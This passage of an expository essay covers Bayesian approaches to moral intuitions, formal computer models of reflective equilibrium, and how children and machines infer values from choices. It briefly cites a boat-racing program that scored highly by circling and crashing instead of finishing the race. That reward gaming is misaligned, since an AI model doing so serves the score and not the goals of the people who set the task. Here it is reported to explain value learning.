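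Beckstead argues that methods for handling noisy data apply to moral philosophy even if it does not rest on observation, because they apply even in mathematics. For example, a person might be unable to prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but have a test for continuity that fails 20% of the time. If the errors are independent and about 80 out of 100 tests on a function indicate that it is continuous, she can be very confident that it is. If the test always fails on the same kinds of function, repeating it won't help. This is a good argument, although she, unlike the diner, might later find a proof.

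### A second intuition about meat

Hänni and Popper apply the point about shared errors to a diner who has the intuition that eating meat for dinner would be wrong, and later has the same intuition about eating it as a late-night snack. If theory B is true, both intuitions are mistaken, but a single bias in favour of animals could explain both, so the second adds little evidence against B beyond the first.

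The table shows what happens to the diner's credence in A, which was 0.69 after the first intuition, under different assumptions about the second.

| Errors in the two intuitions | Probability of the second if A is true, given the first | Probability of the second if B is true, given the first | Credence in A after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Partly shared | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
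| Entirely shared | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

A diner who wrongly assumed the answers were independent could become almost certain of A by asking the same question repeatedly. Hänni and Popper wonder whether we can learn only a limited amount from intuition. Morality might vary along a couple of dozen independent dimensions, such as freedom versus order, and intuition might be reliable on some and unreliable on others. Once a theory's error model specifies where intuition is unreliable, further intuitions would no longer count against the theory. Inventing very unusual thought experiments might then help by producing intuitions with different errors, though people may also be worse at judging strange cases.

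### Settling bets between theories

Hänni and Popper also argue that a rational person should give more influence to theories that have predicted her intuitions well. Their argument relies on a result from Desai, Critch and Russell's *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) about a machine that acts for several people with different goals and different beliefs about the world. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging the policies by their own beliefs.

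In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot and thinks it will otherwise look green, while Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, although one of them will get nothing.

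A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's interests fixed, equal weights would split the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. To follow the policy they prefer, the robot can instead start with weights of 0.5 each and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot sees. If the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.

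Desai and colleagues proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it can be described this way for some choice of starting weights. They describe the machine as settling a bet between its owners. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights never shift relative to each other, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

They also tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake. The first owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed its moves failed 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row, a run with only about a 17% chance under the second owner's beliefs. When moves could fail, the first one failed, and the agent stopped giving the first owner any weight.

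### The sequential model

Hänni and Popper replace the owners with moral theories and the robot's observations with intuitions. In the simplest version of their model, a person repeatedly goes through four kinds of state:

1. She learns the morally relevant facts about her options and chooses one.
2. The consequences of her choice occur, and each theory assigns them a value.
3. She considers a moral claim, such as the claim that animal welfare matters.
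4. She receives an intuition that the claim is true or that it is false.

The theories agree about all empirical facts, including what each action would cause. They differ on the value of the consequences, which moral claims are true, and possibly how intuition goes wrong. So they can give different probabilities to an observation only when it is an intuition. The moral truths and the facts about how her intuition errs never change.

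Under these assumptions, a policy is Pareto optimal for the theories exactly when there are starting weights w, one for each theory, such that she always takes an action with the highest value of

Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(intuitions so far) × Vᵢ(action)

where Pᵢ(intuitions so far) is the probability that theory i gave to the intuitions she has had, and Vᵢ(action) is the choiceworthiness that theory i expects from the action and what follows it. If the starting weights are her credences, this is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness and updating those credences by Bayes' rule.

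Updating can change what the diner should order. With credence 0.05 in A, the diner should order the meat, which has an expected choiceworthiness of +5. After one intuition that animals matter, the weights are 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for A and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for B. The meat now scores 0.045 × (−90) + 0.095 × 10 = −3.1, so the diner should order the vegetarian meal, which scores 0.

The theorem also counts against a natural version of My Favourite Theory, on which the diner follows whichever theory is currently more probable. Suppose the diner starts with credence 0.2 in A and is first offered an option worth +1 under B and −100 under A. Later, after considering whether animals matter, the diner is offered an option worth +1 under A and −100 under B. Declining either option is worth 0. The diner takes the first option, and takes the second if the intuition favours animals, because A is then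 more probable. The expected value of this policy is −100 + 0.9 × 1 = −99.1 under A and 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9 under B. Declining both options would be better under both theories.

However, the theorem does not require anyone to learn. A diner who puts all the starting weight on B, and never changes it, also follows a Pareto optimal policy. The theorem also does not show that predicting intuitions well is a sign of moral truth. Alice gets the cake because she predicted its colour, which has no bearing on whether she deserves it. The link between intuition and morality is an assumption of the model, in which each intuition depends on the moral truth and on the ways intuition errs.

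Hänni and Popper's paper is a draft from June 2023. Its appendix derives their theorem from the one about machines. The appendix also has an unfinished footnote, meant to explain why intuitions are independent of past empirical observations.

### Explaining intuitions away

The main weakness of the method is that a theory can remain credible despite any intuition if it is paired with a suitable error model. Suppose the diner splits the 0.8 credence in theory B between two versions. In the first, intuitions about animals are fairly reliable, so an intuition that animals matter has probability 0.1. In the second, people have a strong bias towards animals, so the same intuition has probability 0.9, as it does under theory A. The table shows the diner's credences as these intuitions accumulate, assuming they are independent given each hypothesis.

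| | At the start | After one | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Theory B, reliable intuitions | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Theory B, biased intuitions | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The evidence eliminates the version of B with reliable intuitions, but it can't distinguish A from the version with biased ones. The diner gave those two hypotheses equal priors, so their credences stay equal. If the diner had given the biased version a prior of only 0.01, the credence in A would approach 0.95. In both cases, the diner's priors determine the final credence in A.

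Studying the bias directly might help. Psychologists could check whether people who have never had a pet are less likely to have the intuition, as they should be if affection for pets causes the bias. But such a result would not show that the intuition is wrong, because living with animals might teach people something true about them. When intuitions contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The same problem affects attempts to infer people's values from their choices, because a mistake and an unusual preference can lead to the same choice.

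### When different priors converge

Bayesians often answer worries about priors by arguing that evidence will eventually outweigh the priors. Suppose two diners start with credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in theory A, and both accept that an intuition that animals matter has a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false. Three independent intuitions of this kind will raise their credences to about 0.995 and above 0.999.

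Vallinder describes a general theorem of this kind, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It concerns two people who watch the same endless sequence of zeros and ones and update by Bayes' rule. If they give probability zero to exactly the same claims about the sequence, each will be certain that their credences will eventually get arbitrarily close. Vallinder notes that this certainty could be misplaced and that real people only receive a finite amount of evidence.

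Moral disagreement creates a further problem, because the theorem concerns credences about the sequence itself. Let 1 stand for an intuition that animals matter and 0 for an intuition that they don't. Suppose two diners both start with credence 0.2 in A, and in a long series of intuitions nine out of ten favour animals. The first diner uses likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 and becomes almost certain of A. The second thinks such intuitions have probability 0.9 under either theory and stays at 0.2. Both now expect the next intuition to favour animals with probability of about 0.9, but they still disagree about whether animals matter. More intuitions of the same kind can't resolve this, because the diners disagree about whether those intuitions are evidence for A.

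### Choosing the priors

One way to choose priors is to give every possibility the same probability. Vallinder explains that the result depends on how people describe the possibilities. Rain gets 1/2 if the possibilities are rain and no rain, but 2/3 if they are moderate rain, heavy rain and no rain. Similarly, the diner could start by giving 1/2 to the view that animals matter and 1/2 to the view that they don't. If the diner instead splits the first view into three theories, on which only mammals, all vertebrates or all animals matter, the view that at least some animals matter gets 3/4.

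Many recent defenders of giving each possibility equal credence accept that the result depends on how the possibilities are described. They think the rule applies once someone has settled on a list of possibilities, usually the most detailed one she has in mind. This makes the rule consistent, but someone who has read more about animal ethics might then start with a higher credence that animals matter just because she knows more versions of that view.

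Another way is to favour simpler theories, those with fewer adjustable parts. Beckstead thinks this could matter a great deal if moral error is common. As evidence that it is, he cites the long history of confident support for practices such as slavery, psychological research on biases, and impossibility theorems like Arrhenius's. Someone who already values simplicity and comes to expect more error should move towards simpler theories. For example, a person torn between rule consequentialism and a theory with many separate duties might shift towards rule consequentialism, even if the other theory fits her intuitions better.

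The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity should count for much in ethics, and Beckstead does not try to settle the question. Scientists can check whether simpler curves have predicted new measurements better, but there is no comparable record showing that simpler moral theories are more often true.

Beckstead also allows priors to depend on hunches about which theories are likely. This may be unavoidable, but it weakens his advice to rely more on priors when intuitions are unreliable. He thinks judgements about general principles are also less reliable than most people believe, and a hunch that a theory is true may come from the same upbringing as the intuitions it is supposed to correct.

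All these methods apply only to theories the diner has thought of. If a friend describes a new theory, the diner has no prior credence in it for Bayes' rule to update, and has to decide how much credence to move to it from the old theories.

### What the intuitions measure

The method assumes that intuitions are evidence about morality, which debunking arguments dispute. Hänni and Popper suggest that a theory giving animals no weight might predict a lack of guilt, but that prediction needs the further assumption that guilt tends to follow wrongdoing.

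Vallinder considers whether a moral theory's track record could instead count as evidence for it. Jeremy Bentham used his utilitarianism to argue for equal rights for women and for decriminalising homosexual acts, when most people disagreed. Immanuel Kant condemned homosexuality and thought that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects. Widespread opinion today is closer to Bentham's, which might look like a successful prediction, though Vallinder warns that the difference may reflect the two men's temperaments rather than their theories. The comparison also uses present-day moral opinion as the standard for judging the theories, so it can't show that such opinion is reliable.

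The assumption is easier to defend for an antirealist who takes intuitions to reveal a person's own reflective preferences, roughly what she would want after careful thought. A diner's immediate reaction to a meal plausibly carries some information about what she would think of it on reflection. She can partly test this by thinking carefully about a few meals and checking how often she still agrees with her first reaction.

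On this reading, though, two diners' intuitions may be evidence about different things. In that case, one diner's intuition is evidence about the other's preferences only if the two diners are alike, and there is no reason to expect their credences to converge. The model's assumption that moral truths never change also becomes doubtful, because a year of vegetarian meals might change what a diner would want on reflection.

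Beckstead raises another difficulty for views that base morality on idealised preferences. If a slave owner would still have approved of slavery after careful reflection, he may have made no moral mistake by his own standards. Beckstead thinks that people in the past clearly did make serious moral mistakes, and that failing to explain this counts against a theory of morality.

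## Reflective equilibrium as a step-by-step procedure

Moral philosophers compare their judgements about cases with general principles more often than they calculate likelihoods, which few of them do. They revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. "Reflective equilibrium" refers both to this fit and to the method of reaching it. Vallinder thinks the method is probably the standard one in the study of moral knowledge, if there is one.

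### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who wanted to know what justifies rules of inference. He answered that we justify a rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we can change the rule or reject the inference. John Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics to defend his theory of justice.

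Rawls started from what he called considered judgements. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In 1951 he allowed only judgements about particular, actual cases, but by the 1970s he allowed them at any level of generality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgements still differ from principles because judgements are the views a person actually holds, while principles are candidate descriptions of her moral outlook and always cover more than one case.

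Rawls also distinguished narrow from wide equilibrium. A person can reach narrow equilibrium with a few small adjustments to her judgements and principles, but wide equilibrium requires her to consider rival moral views and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels developed the wide version in 1979 by adding background theories, which limit the principles she can accept. For the diner, narrow equilibrium means finding a principle that fits their judgements about meals. To reach wide equilibrium, they would also have to examine the best case for the rival theory, the science of animal pain, and the argument that tribal tendencies explain why people give other species less weight.

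*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025), which introduces a collection of papers on the method, takes the method's popularity as a sign that its key idea suits how many philosophers are inclined to think. Popularity doesn't show that the method works, and critics have complained that it is too vague to test.

### A score for how well beliefs fit

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered this complaint with a model that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed set of valid arguments that link them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her commitments can conflict given the arguments, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

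The model scores each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F

The three weights α add up to 1. Each of the other terms equals 1 − x², where x measures a shortfall. N is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

- Account (A) measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 penalty point. Each sentence that the theory implies and the person has no view on adds 0.3. Here x is the total divided by N.
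- Systematicity (S) rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- Faithfulness (F) measures how much of the starting point survives. Here x is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divided by N.

Because of the squaring, a single mismatch costs little and each further one costs more.

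The person first picks the theory with the highest score given her commitments. She then picks the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and keeps alternating until neither step changes anything. No step can lower the score and the number of combinations of theory and commitments is finite, so the process always stops. It may stop short of a global optimum, which is a combination that no other combination outscores. In a full equilibrium, the combination is a global optimum and the person accepts exactly what her theory implies.

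### Two diners

Take a topic with five sentences:

- Animal principle: it is wrong to make an animal suffer greatly for a small pleasure.
- Human principle: an act is wrong only if it harms a human being.
- Cat: burning a cat for fun is wrong.
- Fox: hunting foxes for sport is wrong.
- Meat: ordering the meat is wrong.

Given the obvious facts, the animal principle implies the last three sentences, and the human principle implies their negations. So each principle implies that the other is false.

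The first diner starts by believing that burning the cat and hunting foxes are wrong and that ordering the meat is not wrong. The table gives the scores of four possible theories, using the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose for their own examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness). Faithfulness is 1 for all four because the diner has not changed any commitments yet.

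| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal principle | 0.898 | 1 | 0.964 |
| "Burning a cat is wrong" alone | 0.788 | 1 | 0.926 |
| The three starting judgements as principles | 0.986 | 0.84 | 0.907 |
| Human principle | 0.730 | 1 | 0.905 |

The animal principle receives a penalty of 1 for contradicting the judgement about meat and 0.6 for taking a position on the two principles, on which the diner has no view. Its account score is therefore 1 − (1.6/5)², or about 0.898. No other theory has a higher overall score.

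The diner now revises their commitments. Keeping the judgement about meat while accepting everything else the principle implies would score 0.986. Reversing that judgement lowers faithfulness to 0.96 but raises account to 1, for a score of 0.996. The diner therefore concludes that ordering the meat is wrong. No further change raises the score, and the result is a full equilibrium.

A second diner agrees about the cat and the meat but thinks there is nothing wrong with hunting foxes. The human principle now scores 0.964 and the animal principle 0.905, so this diner adopts the human principle, then gives up the belief that burning a cat is wrong in order to fit it. The final score is again 0.996. The diners began by disagreeing about foxes and ended by disagreeing about all five sentences. The score gives each of them feedback at every step, but it doesn't show which of them has moved closer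 to the truth.

The weights matter as much as the starting point. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weight given to faithfulness. If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the first diner still adopts the animal principle but keeps the judgement that ordering the meat is not wrong, because keeping it now scores 0.992 and reversing it scores 0.988. The process then stops at an inconsistent set of beliefs, which Beisbart and colleagues would not count as an equilibrium. They suggest several ways to set the weights, such as leaving them to each person or choosing values that give the results defenders of the method expect. The second option would make the model a poor test of the method, since its plausible results would be partly built in.

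### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tested their model on a topic with seven sentences, in which each of two rival principles implies four other sentences or negations. In one case the starting commitments contradicted each other, and the process removed the contradiction. They then ran the process on 500 random sets of starting commitments. It ended at a global optimum in 95% of the runs, and 75% of those were full equilibria. In another 500 runs they varied the weights instead, and the figures were 88% and 65%.

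Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran a much larger test in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Introduction). They generated 200 random networks of arguments over six to nine sentences, with 20 sets of starting commitments for each size of network. They tried 36 combinations of weights on each of four versions of the model, which made 576,000 set-ups. Where several choices tied for the best score, they followed each one, which produced over 4.1 million runs.

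Two of the versions replaced 1 − x² with 1 − x because the original paper did not justify the squaring. Two allowed the person to change her view of only one sentence at each step, which is more realistic because nobody can compare every possible moral theory before choosing one. The table gives results from the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*.

| Version | End points that were global optima | Global optima that the process reached |
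|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% |
| Original with 1 − x | 73% | 33% |
| One change at a time | 33% | 27% |
| One change at a time with 1 − x | 45% | 14% |

Even the original version can miss the global optimum, the best combination of theory and commitments, because it never changes both at once. Freivogel and Cacean compare this to searching a chessboard by looking only along the current row or column. The versions that make one change at a time got worse at finding global optima as the number of sentences grew, which is discouraging because a real moral outlook has far more than nine sentences.

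Full equilibria were rare. In the original version, about 9% of end points (42,660 of 458,147) were full equilibria, compared with about 71% in the first 500 runs by Beisbart and colleagues. The difference probably comes from using many weightings and less tidy arguments. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the results depend too much on the set-up to support a general verdict on any version.

They also identify a flaw in the measure of systematicity. Every theory with a single principle scores 1, however little follows from it, which is why "burning a cat is wrong" counted as being as systematic as the animal principle. Suppose a third diner starts with only the judgements about the cat and the meat. The best first theory is one of those judgements on its own, and the diner gives up the other to fit it. The animal principle would lead to an equally high final score, but the process never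 reaches it. In the appendix *Trivial Endpoints*, they count the extreme case, in which one commitment is paired with a one-principle theory. These made up 0.9% of global optima in the original version, but 8.1% when 1 − x replaced the squared form.

### Meeting a principle for the first time

The model assumes that every sentence is on the list from the start, but real moral thinking often begins when someone hears a new idea. Vallinder's example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a person who wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. Someone who has never heard the story has no credence in the claim that the person must stay connected, and hasn't suspended judgement about it either, because that would require having considered it.

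Updating by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalisation, can only revise credences she already has, so it cannot determine what credence she should adopt. She could set aside some credence for "a theory I haven't thought of", but critics object that she would then be assigning a probability to something she does not understand.

Vallinder calls such a change awareness growth and describes two forms. In a refinement, a person divides possibilities she already recognised into finer ones, as when she realises that a warm day could be windy or calm. In an expansion, she adds a possibility that none of the old ones covered, as when she has considered only clear and rainy skies and realises that it could snow.

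Under one proposed rule, reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the ratios between her old credences. Vallinder reports a counterexample from Stefánsson and Steele. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. It seems reasonable for this to lower your credence in an affair by a larger proportion than your credence that your partner is overworked, which changes the ratio between them. A weaker rule, awareness rigidity, requires only that your credences stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. This allows the ratio to change, because the party was not one of the old possibilities.

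When someone thinks of a principle that implies some of her existing judgements, Vallinder treats it as a refinement. Suppose the diner has so far considered only foxes and meat, and has credence 0.3 that ordering the meat is wrong. Of this, 0.2 goes to the possibility that both are wrong and 0.1 to the possibility that only the meat is. A friend then suggests the animal principle. It implies that both are wrong, so the diner gives it part of the 0.2, perhaps 0.15.

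Awareness rigidity requires the credence about meat to stay at 0.3. But the point of reflective equilibrium is that a principle can change a person's mind about cases, so Vallinder splits the process into two steps. The diner first makes room for the principle without changing any old credence, and then reflects on it. Suppose reflection raises the diner's credence in the principle from 0.15 to 0.5. The credences in everything incompatible with it shrink in proportion, from a total of 0.85 to 0.5. The credence that ordering the meat is wrong becomes 0.5 + 0.15 × (0.5/0.85), or about 0.59. (This way of spreading a change in one credence to the others is called Jeffrey conditionalisation.)

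No rule determined either the 0.15 or the 0.5. Two people could start with the same credences, hear the same principle and end up with very different views without either breaking a rule of rationality. Vallinder accepts this and concludes that rationality constrains changes in moral belief less than Bayesians might expect.

Vallinder's definition of equilibrium is also permissive. A person's credences must fit the rules of probability, or be extendable to a full set that does, and must cover both principles and particular judgements. Someone who divides her credence equally between ten very different principles would qualify. He mentions that one could also require a high credence in some principle that would survive new information. That requirement would be closer to what Rawls had in mind, but it would rule out many thoughtful people who are still undecided.

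For people who simply accept or reject claims, Vallinder requires a principle that implies all their judgements. This requirement seems to risk overfitting. He replies that judgements which survive repeated revision are no longer likely to be noise. That seems too optimistic, because a bias that affects both a person's judgements and her sense of which principles are plausible could survive any number of revisions.

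### When the starting judgements are bad

The second diner illustrates the oldest worry about the method. If people start with bad judgements, making them fit together may only produce a more consistent set of bad judgements. The process can even remove good ones, as it did with the cat.

Defenders can reply that a person may give more weight to commitments she is surer of. Beisbart and colleagues left such weights out to keep the model simple, but say they would be easy to add. A second diner who was much surer about the cat than about foxes might then have rejected the human principle. Weighting helps people who are surer of their true commitments than of their false ones, but not someone who is most confident where he is most wrong, as many defenders of slavery seem to have been.

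A different reply is that starting commitments deserve some trust before anyone makes them fit together. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, hold that reflective equilibrium requires more than coherence. One reason for including faithfulness to starting commitments in the model is that they have some credibility of their own. If they do, a position that preserves and organises many of them is supported by more than its coherence. But someone persuaded by an evolutionary debunking argument would deny that they have this credibility, and the method cannot give it to them.

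Wide equilibrium helps more, because some background theories can be tested against evidence from outside morality. The second diner might learn that his view of fox-hunting came from growing up among hunters, or that foxes suffer more than he supposed, and drop the judgement before it shapes his choice of principle. This help is still incomplete, because knowing where a judgement came from does not show that it is wrong.

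### More than one equilibrium

The two diners reached different equilibria from different starting points, but one starting point can also lead to several equilibria. In one case Beisbart and colleagues describe, a person accepts five sentences that two incompatible principles fit equally well, and a random choice decides which principle she ends up with. Freivogel and Cacean found 714,584 global optima for the original version across about 144,000 set-ups, or about five per set-up on average.

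Discussion may not lead people to agree either. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a community in which every member is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Product on Purpose's *Reflective equilibrium*, a second-hand summary, reports that in simulations Freivogel ran in 2023 on the model by Beisbart and colleagues, agreement increased moderately but full convergence was rare.

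One answer is that a method can justify beliefs without leading everyone to the same ones. Two doctors who have seen different patients can reasonably hold different views about a drug. But the diners are in a weaker position than the doctors, who can pool their records and run a trial. The diners can't run a trial, and if they pool their judgements, they will find that they disagree about foxes.

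How much this matters depends on what moral truth is. A constructivist can accept that each diner's equilibrium is correct for that diner, although this is uncomfortable to accept in the case of the cat. For a realist, at most one of two conflicting equilibria can be entirely true, so reaching equilibrium cannot guarantee truth. A realist can still use the method to find the positions worth taking seriously and divide credence between them. This again requires a normative prior, because both diners' final positions have the same score.

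## Inferring values from what people choose

Two diners who reason the same way can reach opposite moral views because they started with different judgements about fox-hunting. People pick up many of their early moral judgements from others, and psychologists have modelled how a child could infer what adults value from how adults act. Engineers want machines to make similar inferences, so that nobody has to write down every value a machine should follow.

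### Learning whom to care about

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes a model of how children learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. Adults in the model give a weight to each of six categories: themselves, their relatives, their group, people they exchange favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and people in general. A person's importance to an adult is the sum of the weights that apply to that person. If a woman gives 0.3 to relatives, 0.2 to her group and 0.1 to people in general, a brother in her group counts for 0.6 and a foreign stranger for 0.1.

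The child can see adults' choices, such as giving up 5 units of welfare so that somebody else gains 15, but not these weights. Adults usually do what their weights favour, but not always, so the child updates by Bayes' rule. Each sacrifice she sees a parent make for a stranger raises her credence that the parent cares about strangers.

Learning about each adult separately would take too long, so the model is hierarchical. Each person's weights vary around a group average, and the child infers the average and the individual weights together. After watching a few members of a group, the child has reasonable expectations about members she has never met.

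Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly saw choices by its relatives and its own group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained unsure about the other group. This kind of data is enough to learn from if adults choose as the model assumes, but the simulation doesn't show that real children learn this way. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to people's answers in the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

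A child can know what adults value without sharing their values. In the model, she moves her own weights towards those of people she cares about, starting with whoever looks after her. She also adjusts her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. Someone who grew up caring little about outsiders and then comes to love one can resolve the inconsistency by giving more weight to people in general.

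In simulations that started with narrow loyalties, a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment. Broad principles outweighed narrow ones after about three generations when these attachments were random, and after about ten when people mostly became attached to those they already met often. Without the adjustment to feelings, almost nothing changed. The same mechanism can narrow moral concern, because someone who comes to hate one outsider may give less weight to outsiders in general. A clash between feelings and principles is therefore a feedback signal, but the model does not determine which changes are improvements.

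### Learning rules from a few examples

Children also learn rules, and adults rarely spell out what a rule covers. A child who hears "don't steal" has to work out whether she must also stop other people from stealing. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that learners use the size principle, treating the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples as the most probable, other things being equal.

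May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend picks one of several dice with six to ten sides and rolls a number below 6 twelve times in a row. Any of the dice could do this, but the chance on each roll is 5/6 for the six-sided die and only 1/2 for the ten-sided one. The twelve rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (5/3)¹², or about 460 to one.

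A rule against stealing is similarly narrower than a rule against both stealing and allowing theft. Suppose half of all violations of the broader rule are cases of allowing theft. If a child hears about three violations and all are stealing, these examples favour the narrower rule by 2³, or eight to one.

People seem to need even less evidence. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report an earlier finding that participants needed only one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome to infer that a rule prohibited causing it but not allowing it. In the stealing example, a single case would favour the narrower rule by only two to one, so participants probably already expected a narrow rule. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation from the rules they have met, most of which are about what people do, though it could also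 be innate.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people decide whom a rule applies to. They showed violations of an unfamiliar rule to 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8. The violators were sampled from one of two unfamiliar groups, and participants judged whether the rule applied only to that group or to others too. Adults and the 7- and 8-year-olds used the statistical evidence to decide, while the younger children tended to apply the rule to everyone whatever the evidence. Both adults and children chose the inclusive rule more often than a Bayesian model with unbiased priors predicted. This counts against the theory that people automatically assume a group's rules apply only to its members.

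The size principle depends on how the examples reach the learner. If parents comment only on what their child does, she will hear about stealing and never about allowing theft, whichever rule the parents accept. The lack of examples about allowing theft would then not be evidence for the narrower rule. This is a real possibility, because May mentions recorded conversations in which adults often told children only what the children should or shouldn't do.

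Learners also have to decide whether a moral claim holds everywhere. Experiments in Ayars and Nichols's *Rational learners and metaethics* indicate that people treat consensus on a claim as evidence that it does. May compares this to an Australian child who thinks July is a winter month everywhere until she watches films in which it is summer. But a child in a society that unanimously accepted slavery could conclude by the same method that slavery is permissible everywhere.

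May makes a related objection to Nichols's account of moral learning. The evidence in that account is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. For example, Partington and colleagues cite a 1972 report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A Mbuti child who inferred this rule would have learned her community's norm correctly. Her elders' objections would give her ground truth about that norm, but not about whether stealing from villagers is wrong.

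### Inverse reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program is given a reward function and learns how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's choices and produces a reward function that could explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. One motivation is that handwritten reward functions often reward unintended behaviour. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program scored highly by driving in circles and crashing, without finishing the race.

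Since people make mistakes, the method needs an error model that connects what they want to what they do. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which gives each action a the probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect from the action and what follows it, and the sum covers all the available actions. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option.

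Suppose a machine watches the diner choose between meat and a vegetarian meal. If β = 1 and the vegetarian meal is worth 2 more than the meat, the diner orders it with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), or about 0.88. If β = 2 and the vegetarian meal is worth only 1 more, the probability is the same. The machine therefore can't determine from these choices alone whether the diner cares a lot and chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully.

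This doesn't matter much if the machine serves one diner and β never changes, since doubling every reward leaves the diner's preferences the same. It matters more if the machine has to weigh one diner's wishes against another's. It also matters if the diner chooses more carefully on some evenings than others, because the machine could then mistake a careful choice for a strong preference.

Boltzmann rationality also assumes that mistakes are random, but human errors are often systematic. Suppose the machine starts with credence 0.5 that the vegetarian meal is worth 2 more than the meat and 0.5 that it is worth 2 less, with β = 1. The diner orders the meat three times. Each order favours the second hypothesis by about 7.4 to one, so the machine's credence in it rises to about 0.998. If the diner was simply ordering the first item on the menu, the orders don't justify that confidence.

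### Wanting the opposite and choosing badly

A natural response is to let the machine learn the error model too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is difficult. They call whatever turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. The machine sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. For a diner who always orders the vegetarian meal, they include these:

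| What the diner wants | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid meat | Picks the best option |
| To eat meat | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing, as every meal has a reward of 0 | Orders the vegetarian meal whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what the diner in fact does | Picks the best option |

More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine can already predict everything the person will do. Asking the diner doesn't settle the question either, because the answer is also behaviour, and a diner who always picked the worst option would also pick the worst answer.

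When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. The second row of the table is about as simple as the first, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns one row into the other.

The last two rows raise a different problem, because their programs are among the shortest possible. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function also specifies the resulting behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The programs for the last two rows add little to that shortest program.

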